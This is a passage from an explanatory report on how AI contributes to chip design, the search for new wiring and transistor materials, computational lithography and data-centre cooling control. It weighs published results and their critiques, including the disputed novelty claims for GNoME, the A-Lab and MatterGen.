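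The limits on each attempt probably held the agents back. One full round of checking and synthesis on a mid-sized design takes 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours could complete at most four rounds. A chip company could allow far more time. Wang and colleagues also ran the designs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Engineers can therefore fix a mistake in hours, without new masks.

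A design can also give all the right answers and still be worse. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), agents developed a very simple processor into an advanced one. A person set the goals, suggested general directions and approved the work, while the agents did the detailed design. On an FPGA, the processor's speed on CoreMark, a standard test, rose from about 34 rounds a second to 731.

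At one stage the agents added circuits that predict which instructions the processor will need next. The new version used fewer clock cycles than the old one in a quick test of 10 rounds, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds. It was about 2.6% faster for the first 237 rounds, then suddenly slowed down and stayed slow. By Itoh and Kadomoto's figures, any test shorter than about 300 rounds would have shown an overall gain.

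The fault was in another part of the processor, a circuit that predicts whether a read from memory can go ahead before earlier writes have finished. After one wrong prediction, the circuit recorded that the read had to wait. Waiting prevented further mistakes, and the circuit updated its records only after mistakes, so the read kept waiting even when it no longer needed to. The agents traced the problem and changed the circuit to erase the record instead of keeping it.

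An equivalence checker that compared only program results wouldn't have caught this problem, because the slow processor calculated everything correctly. The long test took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including configuring the FPGA, compared with 3.91 hours in a software simulation. Agents could therefore run long tests more often, but only on designs that fit on an FPGA. A large data-centre accelerator might need many FPGAs.

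The finished processor did 12% more work per clock cycle than NaxRiscv, the better of two open-source rivals. But based on its published figures, NaxRiscv completes about 778 rounds a second, compared with 731 for the new processor, because its clock runs faster. It also uses less than half as much of the FPGA's basic circuitry. The two teams used different FPGAs and settings, so the comparison isn't strict, but it shows how much an apparent gain can depend on the measure used.

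### Redwood

The boldest claim comes from the start-up Architect Labs, which in August 2026 announced Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI on little power. The company says two people wrote the specification and its AI system did the rest in under two weeks, including the RTL code, the tests and the software that runs on the chip.

Redwood has run Qwen models on an FPGA at 250 megahertz, which shows that Architect Labs' system can produce a complete, working accelerator. The claim that Redwood beats a commercial chip is based on a projection. Architect Labs used its FPGA measurements to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process, and compared that estimate with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. It projects that Redwood would have 1.75 times the Orin Nano's speed at a little over half the power, or 3.4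 times the performance per watt.

Nobody can confirm that figure until a factory makes the chip. The company also reports that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs and that its tests covered more than 95% of the design. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, so a design with high coverage can still have a fault that appears only after an unusual series of events. The designs that failed retesting in *AIChipBench* are a good reason for caution. Redwood competes with a small chip for robots, and even if it performs as projected, a company couldn't use it to train a leading model.

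### Narrower or broader AI?

Most of the agents above run on general-purpose language models, whose training covers machine learning and most other subjects, whereas AlphaChip learned only about layouts. Itoh and Kadomoto, for example, used GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Qwen model. Two recent products show how companies are trying to make such models better at chip design.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would build GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes it as a specialised model for operating EDA tools. The companies plan to train it to use these tools as a professional engineer would, in both design and verification. General models can already run the tools, as OpenAI's work on Jalapeño and AMD's chips shows, so the new model's advantage would come from practice in using them.

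Ricursive Intelligence trained the model behind its chip-design platform from scratch, and Ripple-65B Preview is a general-purpose version of it. Ripple has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, with extra weight on code. It scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of how well agents complete programming tasks, the highest score for an American model that anyone can download. The company hasn't published chip-design results, so it is unclear whether the model is better at designing chips than other good programming models.

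Both products are specialised, but neither company describes leaving any subject out of its model's training. GPT-Synopsys adds training in chip design to a frontier model's existing knowledge. *ACE-RTL* (2026) identifies a similar approach, training a language model further on examples of RTL code, as one of the two main directions in RTL code research. Chip-design AI has therefore gained broader knowledge since AlphaChip, even as companies train it more intensively for one job.

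Broad knowledge is useful because an agent has to read specifications, write test programs, interpret error messages and borrow ideas from published work, as well as write circuits. MiracleGro gives its agents a database of research on computer architecture. A model could do all of this without knowing how to train a neural network, but none of these projects compared such a model with a general one.

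A chip company could probably afford to filter machine learning out of the training data for a model the size of Ricursive's Ripple, though it would have to accept any resulting loss in engineering ability. Ricursive spent $32 million on Ripple, including research and failed experiments. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 200 times as much as each of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology.

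## AI in materials, wiring and lithography research

Human and AI chip designers are limited to the metals, insulators and feature sizes that factories can offer, so improving these would help every design. This research belongs mostly to physics and chemistry, so leaving out machine learning knowledge should be less of a handicap here than in most work on AI hardware. Wiring is one of the most pressing problems because copper, the standard metal, conducts badly in the very thin wires that new chips need.

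### Why thin wires resist current

Electrons moving through a metal lose their forward motion when they scatter off vibrating atoms and impurities. The average distance between these events is called the mean free path. *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects* (Tyner, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 39 nanometres (nm) for copper. Few electrons reach the surface of a thick wire before something else scatters them, but many do in a wire thinner than the mean free path. Electrons also scatter at grain boundaries, where the metal's small crystals meet.

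The Fuchs–Sondheimer model estimates the effect of surfaces. For a film that isn't too thin, it gives approximately

ρ = ρ₀ × [1 + (3/8) × (λ/d) × (1 − p)]

Here ρ is the film's resistivity (how strongly the material resists current), ρ₀ the resistivity of a thick piece of the same metal, λ the mean free path, d the film's thickness, and p the share of electrons that bounce off the surface like light off a mirror and so keep their forward motion. In copper, p is close to zero, so a 40 nm film has 1 + 0.375 × 39/40 = 1.37 times the bulk resistivity. The ratio rises to 1.73 at 20 nm and 2.46 at 10 nm, although the formula is less reliable for films that thin.

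The companion Mayadas–Shatzkes model covers grain boundaries. If the grains in the 40 nm film are also 40 nm across, and each boundary reflects a quarter of the electrons, the boundaries add about 46% to the bulk resistivity. A square wire 40 nm wide has side walls as well as a top and bottom, which doubles the surface effect from 37% to 73%. Together, the two effects give about 2.2 times the bulk resistivity, and measurements of real wires this wide have found about 2.5 times. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* cites Samsung materials scientist Jun Hwan Moon for a roughly tenfold increase in resistivity in wires narrower than 10 nm.

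Copper also tends to leak into the insulator around it, so manufacturers line each wire with a barrier that conducts poorly. If a wire is 12 nm wide and needs 2 nm of barrier on each side, only 8 nm is left for copper.

Higher wire resistance delays signals and wastes power. Suppose wires cause 30% of the delay along a chip's slowest path, and a new metal cuts their resistance by 20%. The total delay falls by 6%, so the clock could run about 6.4% faster.

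### Candidates to replace copper

In the Fuchs–Sondheimer formula, the extra resistivity from surfaces is proportional to ρ₀ × λ, the bulk resistivity times the electron mean free path. In very thin wires this product matters more than bulk resistivity alone, so a metal that conducts worse than copper in a thick cable can match or beat it on a chip. In 2016 Gall, a researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, calculated the product for the 20 most conductive elements. In the limit of narrow wires, rhodium, iridium and nickel would conduct 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6 times as well as copper. Molybdenum, cobalt and ruthenium would do about equally well. Gall notes in a later review that measurements on carefully grown films were worse than predicted for many metals. Iridium is the most promising metal by these measurements, followed by ruthenium and rhodium.

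*Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) explains that ruthenium can also do without a barrier and needs only a thin layer to help it stick, so more of the wire's width carries current. *Thickness dependence of the resistivity of Platinum group metal thin films* (2017) reports that the resistivity of ruthenium and iridium depends much less on thickness than copper's does, mainly because their electrons have shorter mean free paths.

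Unlike these metals, niobium phosphide becomes less resistive as it gets thinner. *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (Khan, Ramdas and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a resistivity of about 34 microohm-centimetres in a film 1.5 nm thick, compared with typically about 100 for ordinary metals of similar thickness. The researchers attribute the low value to current flowing along the surface, though they haven't settled why the surface conducts so well. They made the film at 400 °C, which a chip's wiring layers can survive, and it didn't need to be a perfect crystal.

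The resistivity of 34 is for the niobium phosphide alone. It excludes the 4 nm layer of niobium underneath, which is more than twice as thick. The two layers together had a resistivity of about 51. When the team used a 1.4 nm niobium layer instead, the resistivity of the niobium phosphide rose. A manufacturer would have to fit both layers into the wire, so the advantage over existing metals would be smaller than the figure of 34 implies.

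AI played little part in finding these candidates. Ruthenium and molybdenum are elements, and physicists evaluated them with calculations and measurements. Khan and colleagues chose niobium phosphide because theory and earlier experiments suggested that materials of its type could carry current along their surfaces.

Researchers have also used computers to screen larger numbers of candidate wiring materials, mostly with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for calculating a material's energy and electrical properties from how its electrons are distributed. In *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026), Maeng, Lim and colleagues examined 2,106 ruthenium compounds and kept 61. *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (2026) picks 13 candidates from 143 compounds, though only six of the 13 beat copper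 on the bulk measures used.

Tyner and colleagues used machine learning only after doing most of the work. They simulated the surface conduction of nanowires and identified titanium sulphide, zirconium diboride and three nitrides as promising. They then trained a model on 3,000 simulated values to predict which other compounds deserve attention. They knew of no laboratory that had made this form of titanium sulphide. It also looks poor on the ordinary measure, ρ₀ × λ, which is about 37 to 41 × 10⁻¹⁶ ohm square metres, compared with about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for copper. Its appeal depends on surface currents that the team calculated at absolute zero, far below the temperatures at which chips run.

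### Transistor channels and insulators

A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that switches the current on and off through a thin insulator. In a very short channel, the gate loses control unless the channel is also very thin, so researchers are interested in two-dimensional materials, which are only one or a few atoms thick. *Low-Dimensional Materials*, a 2026 review, describes how Bagheri and colleagues used machine-learned estimates of the forces between atoms to screen more than 150,000 crystals. They found 3,057 that consist of two-dimensional sheets, and judged that 887 of these might peel apart and were missing from existing databases. These materials are candidates that still need testing, because a good channel must also carry current well and connect to metal contacts.

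For the gate insulator, engineers want a high dielectric constant, κ, which measures how well a material stores electrical energy:

capacitance per unit area = κ × ε₀ / thickness

Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant (κ) of 3.9, so an insulator with a κ of 20 can be about five times as thick and give the gate the same control. Fewer electrons leak through the thicker layer. Insulators between wires need a low κ instead, because stored charge slows the signals.

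AI tools now have a lot of data for finding new gate insulators. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, describe Alexandria, a database with dielectric calculations for about 360,000 entries. It has more accurate band-gap calculations for only about 73,000 entries. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and a gate insulator needs a wide band gap as well as a high dielectric constant (κ). A search that required both calculations could therefore start with at most about a fifth of the dielectric entries, or use a model to predict the missing band gaps.

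### How AI searches for new crystals

Most AI searches for materials follow four steps:

1. A program proposes crystals, either by swapping elements in known ones or by generating new arrangements of atoms.

2. Machine learning quickly estimates each crystal's energy, and DFT checks the best candidates. A low energy isn't enough, because a crystal can break down into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements. A proposed crystal A₃B could split into AB and two leftover atoms of A, with an average energy of −0.5 eV. If A₃B has an energy of −0.4 eV, it is 0.1 eV too high and would tend to split. At −0.6 eV it would be stable. The lowest energies available at every composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and researchers look for crystals on or below it.

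3. A laboratory tries to make the crystal, usually by mixing and heating powders or melting the ingredients together.

4. X-ray diffraction shows how the atoms are arranged, because X-rays bounce off different crystals at different angles. Researchers then measure the property they wanted, such as resistivity.

The calculations have become much faster than the laboratory work. Pires and colleagues argue that the slow step is now deciding which listed compounds are real and how to make them. They put the typical error of a standard DFT energy at tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable.

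### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

GNoME, from Google DeepMind, is a group of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*) first trained it on about 69,000 materials. They then used it to filter candidates, ran density functional theory (DFT) calculations on the most promising ones, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds of this, GNoME filtered more than a billion candidates, and the share of its selected crystals that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%.

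GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with each other. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because 736 is only 0.2% of 381,000 and nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

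In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for compounds in GNoME's lists that were at once new, believable and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. When they picked 10 entries at random from the 384,870 in the database, all 10 closely resembled known structures. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the database.

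Their most serious objection concerns disorder. GNoME often gives two similar elements, such as the rare earths terbium and samarium, separate positions in a repeating pattern. In a real furnace they would probably mix at random over the same positions, and the result would often be a known compound or a slight variation on one. DFT usually misses this because it calculates energies at absolute zero, where randomness brings no benefit. At a higher temperature T, mixing two elements evenly over a set of positions lowers the free energy, which decides what forms, by

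k × T × ln 2 per position

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. At 1,000 kelvin (727 °C) this comes to about 60 meV per position.

Disorder can easily outweigh a compound's predicted stability, as an example from Pires and colleagues shows. They gave a language-model agent access to the Alexandria database and asked it for a new solar-cell material. Its first choice was SrSnS₂, but making the compound from strontium sulphide and tin sulphide would release only 6 meV per atom. Strontium and tin occupy half the atomic positions, so mixing them at random at 1,000 kelvin would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. The agent rejected the compound because it would probably form a disordered alloy.

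Cheetham and Seshadri still think GNoME's methods are promising and suggest building more chemical knowledge into them. GNoME's most relevant result for chips may be its list of about 52,000 layered crystals, compared with roughly 1,000 found by earlier methods. Some could be candidates for transistor channels. The list would shrink if researchers removed duplicates that differ only in an unlikely ordering of atoms.

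### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, automates the third and fourth steps. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes how it plans recipes, drawing on methods from published papers. Robots mix and heat the powders and X-ray the product. Software then identifies what formed and changes the recipe if the attempt failed. The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

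In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data for these compounds and two more that the laboratory had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements shared positions in the crystal, while the predictions had put those elements in separate positions. The software had fitted the X-ray patterns to the predicted structures without properly ruling out known materials.

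The A-Lab team replied in a formal *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They had also removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

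If the 36 confirmations in the correction are right, the A-Lab's robots and software made the intended material in 63% of cases, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The correction withdraws the claim that the products were new to science. For chip research, the A-Lab is therefore better evidence of automated laboratory work than of discovery.

### MatterGen and a compound known since 1971

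Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model that generates crystal structures. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a plausible result in small steps. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) randomly altered the elements, atomic positions and unit cells (the blocks of atoms that repeat throughout a crystal) of 607,683 crystals and trained MatterGen to reverse these changes. With extra training on a property such as stiffness, the model can then aim for a chosen value.

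About 75% of the crystals it generated were within 0.1 eV per atom of a combined hull from several databases, and 61% matched nothing in the reference data. The 0.1 eV limit is generous, since the unstable A₃B in the earlier example would be right at it. Only 3% of the crystals were below the hull.

The team then used MatterGen to generate 8,192 crystals for each of four levels of resistance to compression. Filters cut these to 75, experts chose four, and the laboratory made one, TaCr₂O₆. Its estimated resistance was at most 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the 200-gigapascal target.

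Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the tantalum-chromium material reported by Zeni and colleagues wasn't new either. Tantalum and chromium share positions in the sample, as they do in a compound first reported in 1971. The 1971 compound was in MatterGen's reference data, and ordered versions of it were in the training data. Juelsholt's analysis of the X-ray pattern found more tantalum than Zeni and colleagues had reported, which makes the sample even closer to the 1971 compound. That compound is also slightly harder to compress than the sample, with a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals.

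Zeni and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They called their sample a disordered version of the prediction and had written software to match ordered structures with disordered ones, but the software missed this case. A company searching for a better insulator might not care whether a useful compound is new, but a tool that keeps rediscovering known materials saves it less work than it would expect from the number of predictions.

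### A laboratory test of the databases

The best recent evidence on predicted crystals comes from Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 compounds of three elements that large databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting the ingredients with an electric arc. These were the results:

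| Result | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A less stable arrangement of the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Separation into other compounds | 11 |
| Unidentified products | 4 |

Only three of the six successes, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were clearly new compounds. More than two-thirds of the atoms in the last two are platinum. Other chemists had already reported two of the remaining three successes, and the third had a structure already known for the same three elements in different proportions.

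A failure here doesn't prove that a compound is impossible, because a method other than arc melting might have worked. Success also depends on which compounds a team tries to make. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

Screening the compounds with an existing model could have avoided much of the work. The model estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's chemical formula alone. It put that chance at 18–20% for the three new compounds and above 50% for nine of the ten that formed disordered versions.

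### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory uses the result of each experiment to choose the next. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) describes the usual method, Bayesian optimisation. The laboratory fits a simple statistical model to its measurements and uses it to predict a result, with an uncertainty, for every untried set of conditions. It then runs the experiment expected to give the most information about how to reach the goal. For example, if a film grows well at 500 °C and badly at 700 °C, the laboratory might try 600 °C next because the model's prediction is least certain there.

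Language models can now do some of this reasoning. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide. They grew highly crystalline films and found that the best ones form between 650 and 690 °C. They also wrote an explanation of how temperature affects growth, which people could check and test.

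Growing thin films is close to what a chip factory does, but lithium cobalt oxide is a battery material. The temperature is also too high for wiring, since Khan and colleagues put the limit for adding materials to a partly finished chip at about 500 °C. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes the A-Lab's successor, a sealed version for powders that react with air, which the team also used for battery research, searching for lithium compounds that conduct ions. Published results on chip wires or gate insulators are much harder to find, although a semiconductor company would have good reason to keep such results secret.

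### Printing features with 13.5 nm light

Lithography is the part of chip manufacturing where advanced computing has most clearly helped. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is approximately

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the lighting, the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and it can't go below 0.25 for dense patterns in a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k₁ at 0.3 and an aperture of 0.33, they can print features as small as 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12.3 nm. The newest machines have an aperture of 0.55, which lowers the limit to 7.4 nm.

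The larger aperture requires new machines. Better masks can lower k₁ on machines that a factory already owns. Because of the blur, a mask shaped exactly like the desired circuit would print rounded corners and shortened lines, so engineers have to find a distorted one whose image comes out right. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes this as an inverse problem, in which a program starts with the desired result and works back to the cause. A common model of the light reaching the wafer is

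I = Σ αₖ × |hₖ ⊗ M|²

M is the mask, each hₖ describes one way the optics blur it, αₖ is that blur's weight, and ⊗ applies the blur across the mask. The coating reacts wherever the intensity I is high enough, which produces the printed pattern Z. The program searches for the M that makes Z as close as possible to the target Z*.

The program corrects the shapes on the mask repeatedly. Suppose a wire prints 6 nm too short, and moving the end of its shape on the mask by 1 nm moves the printed end by 0.6 nm. The program extends the shape by 10 nm. This also changes the light falling on neighbouring wires, so the program has to simulate the area again and correct those too. An advanced chip has trillions of shapes to correct.

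*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang et al., 2026), a study by Nvidia and the Belgian research institute imec, describes computational lithography as by far the largest computing workload in chip manufacturing. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this work from ordinary processors to GPUs. Simulating the light often takes about half the computing time, so speeding up that step alone could at most roughly double the overall speed. Nvidia also rewrote the geometry calculations, and it reports that the whole process became up to 57 times as fast.

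Most of this speedup comes from GPUs and better conventional algorithms. Machine learning adds to it by replacing some slow physics calculations with neural networks that predict their results. The team used a small part of the time saved to correct masks for several focus settings instead of one, then printed test patterns at imec. The range of focus and exposure errors that still gave acceptable patterns was 35% larger than with conventional methods, and edge position errors were 19% smaller.

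Nvidia has a commercial interest in these figures, since it sells the software and the GPUs. The figures also don't translate directly into more compute. If better masks raised the share of working chips from 60% to 63%, a factory would get 5% more chips from the same number of wafers. Still, this is a real example of the chip technology loop, because accelerators developed largely for AI help make the next generation of chips. The mask calculation doesn't depend on what the finished chip will run.

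### From a predicted crystal to a production process

A new wiring material takes much longer. The databases describe perfect crystals, and the A-Lab makes powders, but a chip needs a film a few nanometres thick with the same composition across a wafer 300 millimetres wide. The film has to form at a temperature that won't damage the transistors below it, stick to the insulator without reacting with it, and survive the polishing that follows. It also has to resist electromigration, in which a strong current gradually pushes atoms along the wire until the wire breaks.

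Calculations can check some of this in advance. For example, Tyner and colleagues found that titanium sulphide should coexist with silicon dioxide, but that oxygen could turn the sulphide into a different compound. *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* uses the strength of bonds between atoms as a guide to reliability, but notes that such measures don't determine whether a material is suitable. The grain boundaries and surfaces of a real wire depend heavily on how a factory makes it, and they may cancel the advantage that a bulk calculation predicts.

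AI agents can help plan syntheses. The agent that Pires and colleagues built can search 17.4 billion possible reactions between pairs of stable compounds and suggest ingredients, a crucible and a furnace atmosphere. But when the researchers ranked recipes by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists had used. Chemists avoid many of the most energetic reactions because the ingredients are hard to handle in air. The agent needs published experience to judge such practical problems, and there may be none for a new film on a production line.

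Imec's work on wiring shows roughly how long such research takes. According to R&D World, imec began searching for compounds to replace copper at a conference in 2018, ranking candidates by the calculated product of bulk resistivity and electron mean free path (ρ₀ × λ). It then made films of the promising candidates on full-size wafers, which the article describes as a milestone towards wires narrower than 10 nm. Manufacturers have turned to ruthenium for some of the smallest wires, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that copper is still the best material for larger ones.

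## AI in energy supply and cooling

A new wiring material takes many years to reach a chip, but better cooling software can help computers that are already running. The electricity it saves can power more computers. This matters most where a site's power supply is fixed, because the operator can't run another accelerator, however cheap, without electricity for it.

### How often power is the limit

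In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips, and that it might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) reports. The problem was partly one of construction, because Microsoft was short of "shells", meaning empty buildings that already have power and other infrastructure, as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains.

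The main constraint on AI computing capacity also changes over time. *What if we run out of capacity*, an investor's blog post, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in February 2025 that the company was out of GPUs, and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai a year later listing power, land and supply chains as constraints. CNAS found that chips were still scarce in 2026.

Ordinary data centres are less constrained by power. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in April and May for the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. Most had enough power for their near-term plans, though 64% said their managers were at least somewhat concerned about power. Few of these sites are AI campuses, so the survey doesn't show how often a lack of power holds back the largest AI developers, and nobody seems to have published a count.

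Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, 26% more than in 2025. Amir (2026) reports in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* that Gartner thinks access to power, rather than chips, may limit AI by 2030. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right places.

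### Power usage effectiveness

Computers don't receive all the power that enters a data centre. Cooling takes some, and transformers and other electrical equipment lose more. Operators measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers:

power for computers = site power / PUE

A 100-megawatt (MW) site with a PUE of 1.5 has 67 MW for its computers. If cooling and everything else used no power, PUE would be 1 and the computers would get the full 100 MW, a gain of 50%. The largest possible gain is always PUE minus one, so at a PUE of 1.1, where the computers already get 91 MW, it is only 10%.

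Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when larger sites are weighted more heavily. In *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google reports a PUE of 1.09 for its own data centres.

| Sites | PUE | Power for computers at a 100 MW site | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
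| Average in the 2026 survey | 1.52 | 66 MW | 52% |
| Average weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 74 MW | 36% |
| Google's data centres | 1.09 | 92 MW | 9% |

The survey average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, which would let a site with a fixed power supply give its computers 52% more power. Operators made these early gains with simple measures, such as supplying warmer air and keeping hot and cold air apart. Most later progress came from new buildings.

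Google's PUE fell from 1.12 in 2016 to 1.09 in 2026. At a fixed site power, all the improvements over that decade, including AI, therefore increased the power available to the computers by about 2.8%. In 2016, Google was getting about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier. Its PUE had barely changed since 2012, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from the computers.

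PUE doesn't capture some power savings. It counts server fans as computing equipment, so removing them can raise a site's PUE even though the site uses less power. A site can also often lower its PUE by evaporating more water, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes.

### How AI runs a cooling plant

In a typical large cooling plant, chillers (industrial refrigerators) cool water, pumps send it through the building to collect heat, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The settings affect one another. Running the tower fans harder uses more power but sends colder water back to the chillers, which then use less. The best settings change with the weather and the load.

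DeepMind first used AI to advise Google's data centre operators on cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), and two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that recommendations were safe. At one live site, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead by 15%. At Google's average PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would leave about 1.6% more power for computers.

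By 2018 the AI was adjusting the cooling equipment itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and compared possible actions. It discarded actions with low confidence and sent the best remaining one to the site, where a local control system checked it again. Operators could take over at any time. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, measured against the plants' past performance.

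Comparing energy use with past use can mislead if the weather or equipment has changed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better test of a similar system at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing controller alternated daily for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had already tuned the existing controller.

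Their system read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its neural networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. Every five minutes it scored about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, rejected any that seemed likely to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it chose a combination with a less certain outcome to gather data for the networks, which it retrained every day.

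The savings were largest in cool weather and under light loads, which limits how many more computers they allow a site to install. A grid connection limits a site's power at every moment, so an operator has to plan for the hottest afternoons, when the cooling equipment is close to its maximum and the AI can improve little. An average saving of 13% therefore lowers the electricity bill by more than it raises the number of computers that can safely run all year.

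### Measured results since 2025

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent result from a working data centre. The controller learned from existing records instead of experimenting on the live cooling system. In 2,000 hours of tests, it cut cooling energy by 14–21% without breaking any safety limits.

If cooling takes a fraction f of a site's power and AI saves a fraction s of that, the power available for computers rises by

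gain = 1 / (1 − s × f) − 1

If cooling takes 30% of a site's power, cutting cooling energy by 14–21% would give the computers 4.4–6.7% more power. Many sites can't gain that much. At Google's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, everything except the computers takes only 8.3% of the power. Even if all of that went to cooling, a 30% cut in cooling energy would give the computers only 2.5% more power.

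In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) studied Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They built a physics-based simulation of its cooling system and checked it against a year of measurements. The pumps ran at nearly fixed speeds, moving 2.9 times as much water as safety required.

Slowing the pumps can save a lot of energy, as long as the water doesn't get too warm, because pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. For example, if 100 kilograms of water a second carries away 4 MW of heat, the water warms by about 9.5 °C. Cutting the flow by 20% raises that to 11.9 °C and reduces pump power by about 49%.

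In a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, better flow rates and water temperatures saved 27.8% of the system's energy, even with limits on how fast the equipment could adjust. But Frontier's PUE (total facility power divided by computing power) is about 1.05, so the saving would give its computers at most 1.3% more power. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), by the same researchers, found much less waste. It compared the plant with its own usual performance and found 85 megawatt-hours of excess cooling energy in a year, less than 0.1% of the site's electricity. The researchers tested neither method on the live plant.

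In the Uptime survey, only 31% of operators said they would let a trained AI adjust equipment settings such as cooling temperatures, down from 35% a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues add that companies with experience of specialised AI tend to keep their results secret. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also concludes that evidence from real sites hasn't kept up with the algorithms.

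### What the controller needs to know

These controllers need temperatures, flows, power readings and the state of the equipment, but not information about what the computers are doing. A rack that uses 100 kilowatts gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. A forecast of the computers' power use could help a controller prepare for a sudden rise in heat, but that wouldn't require any knowledge of neural networks.

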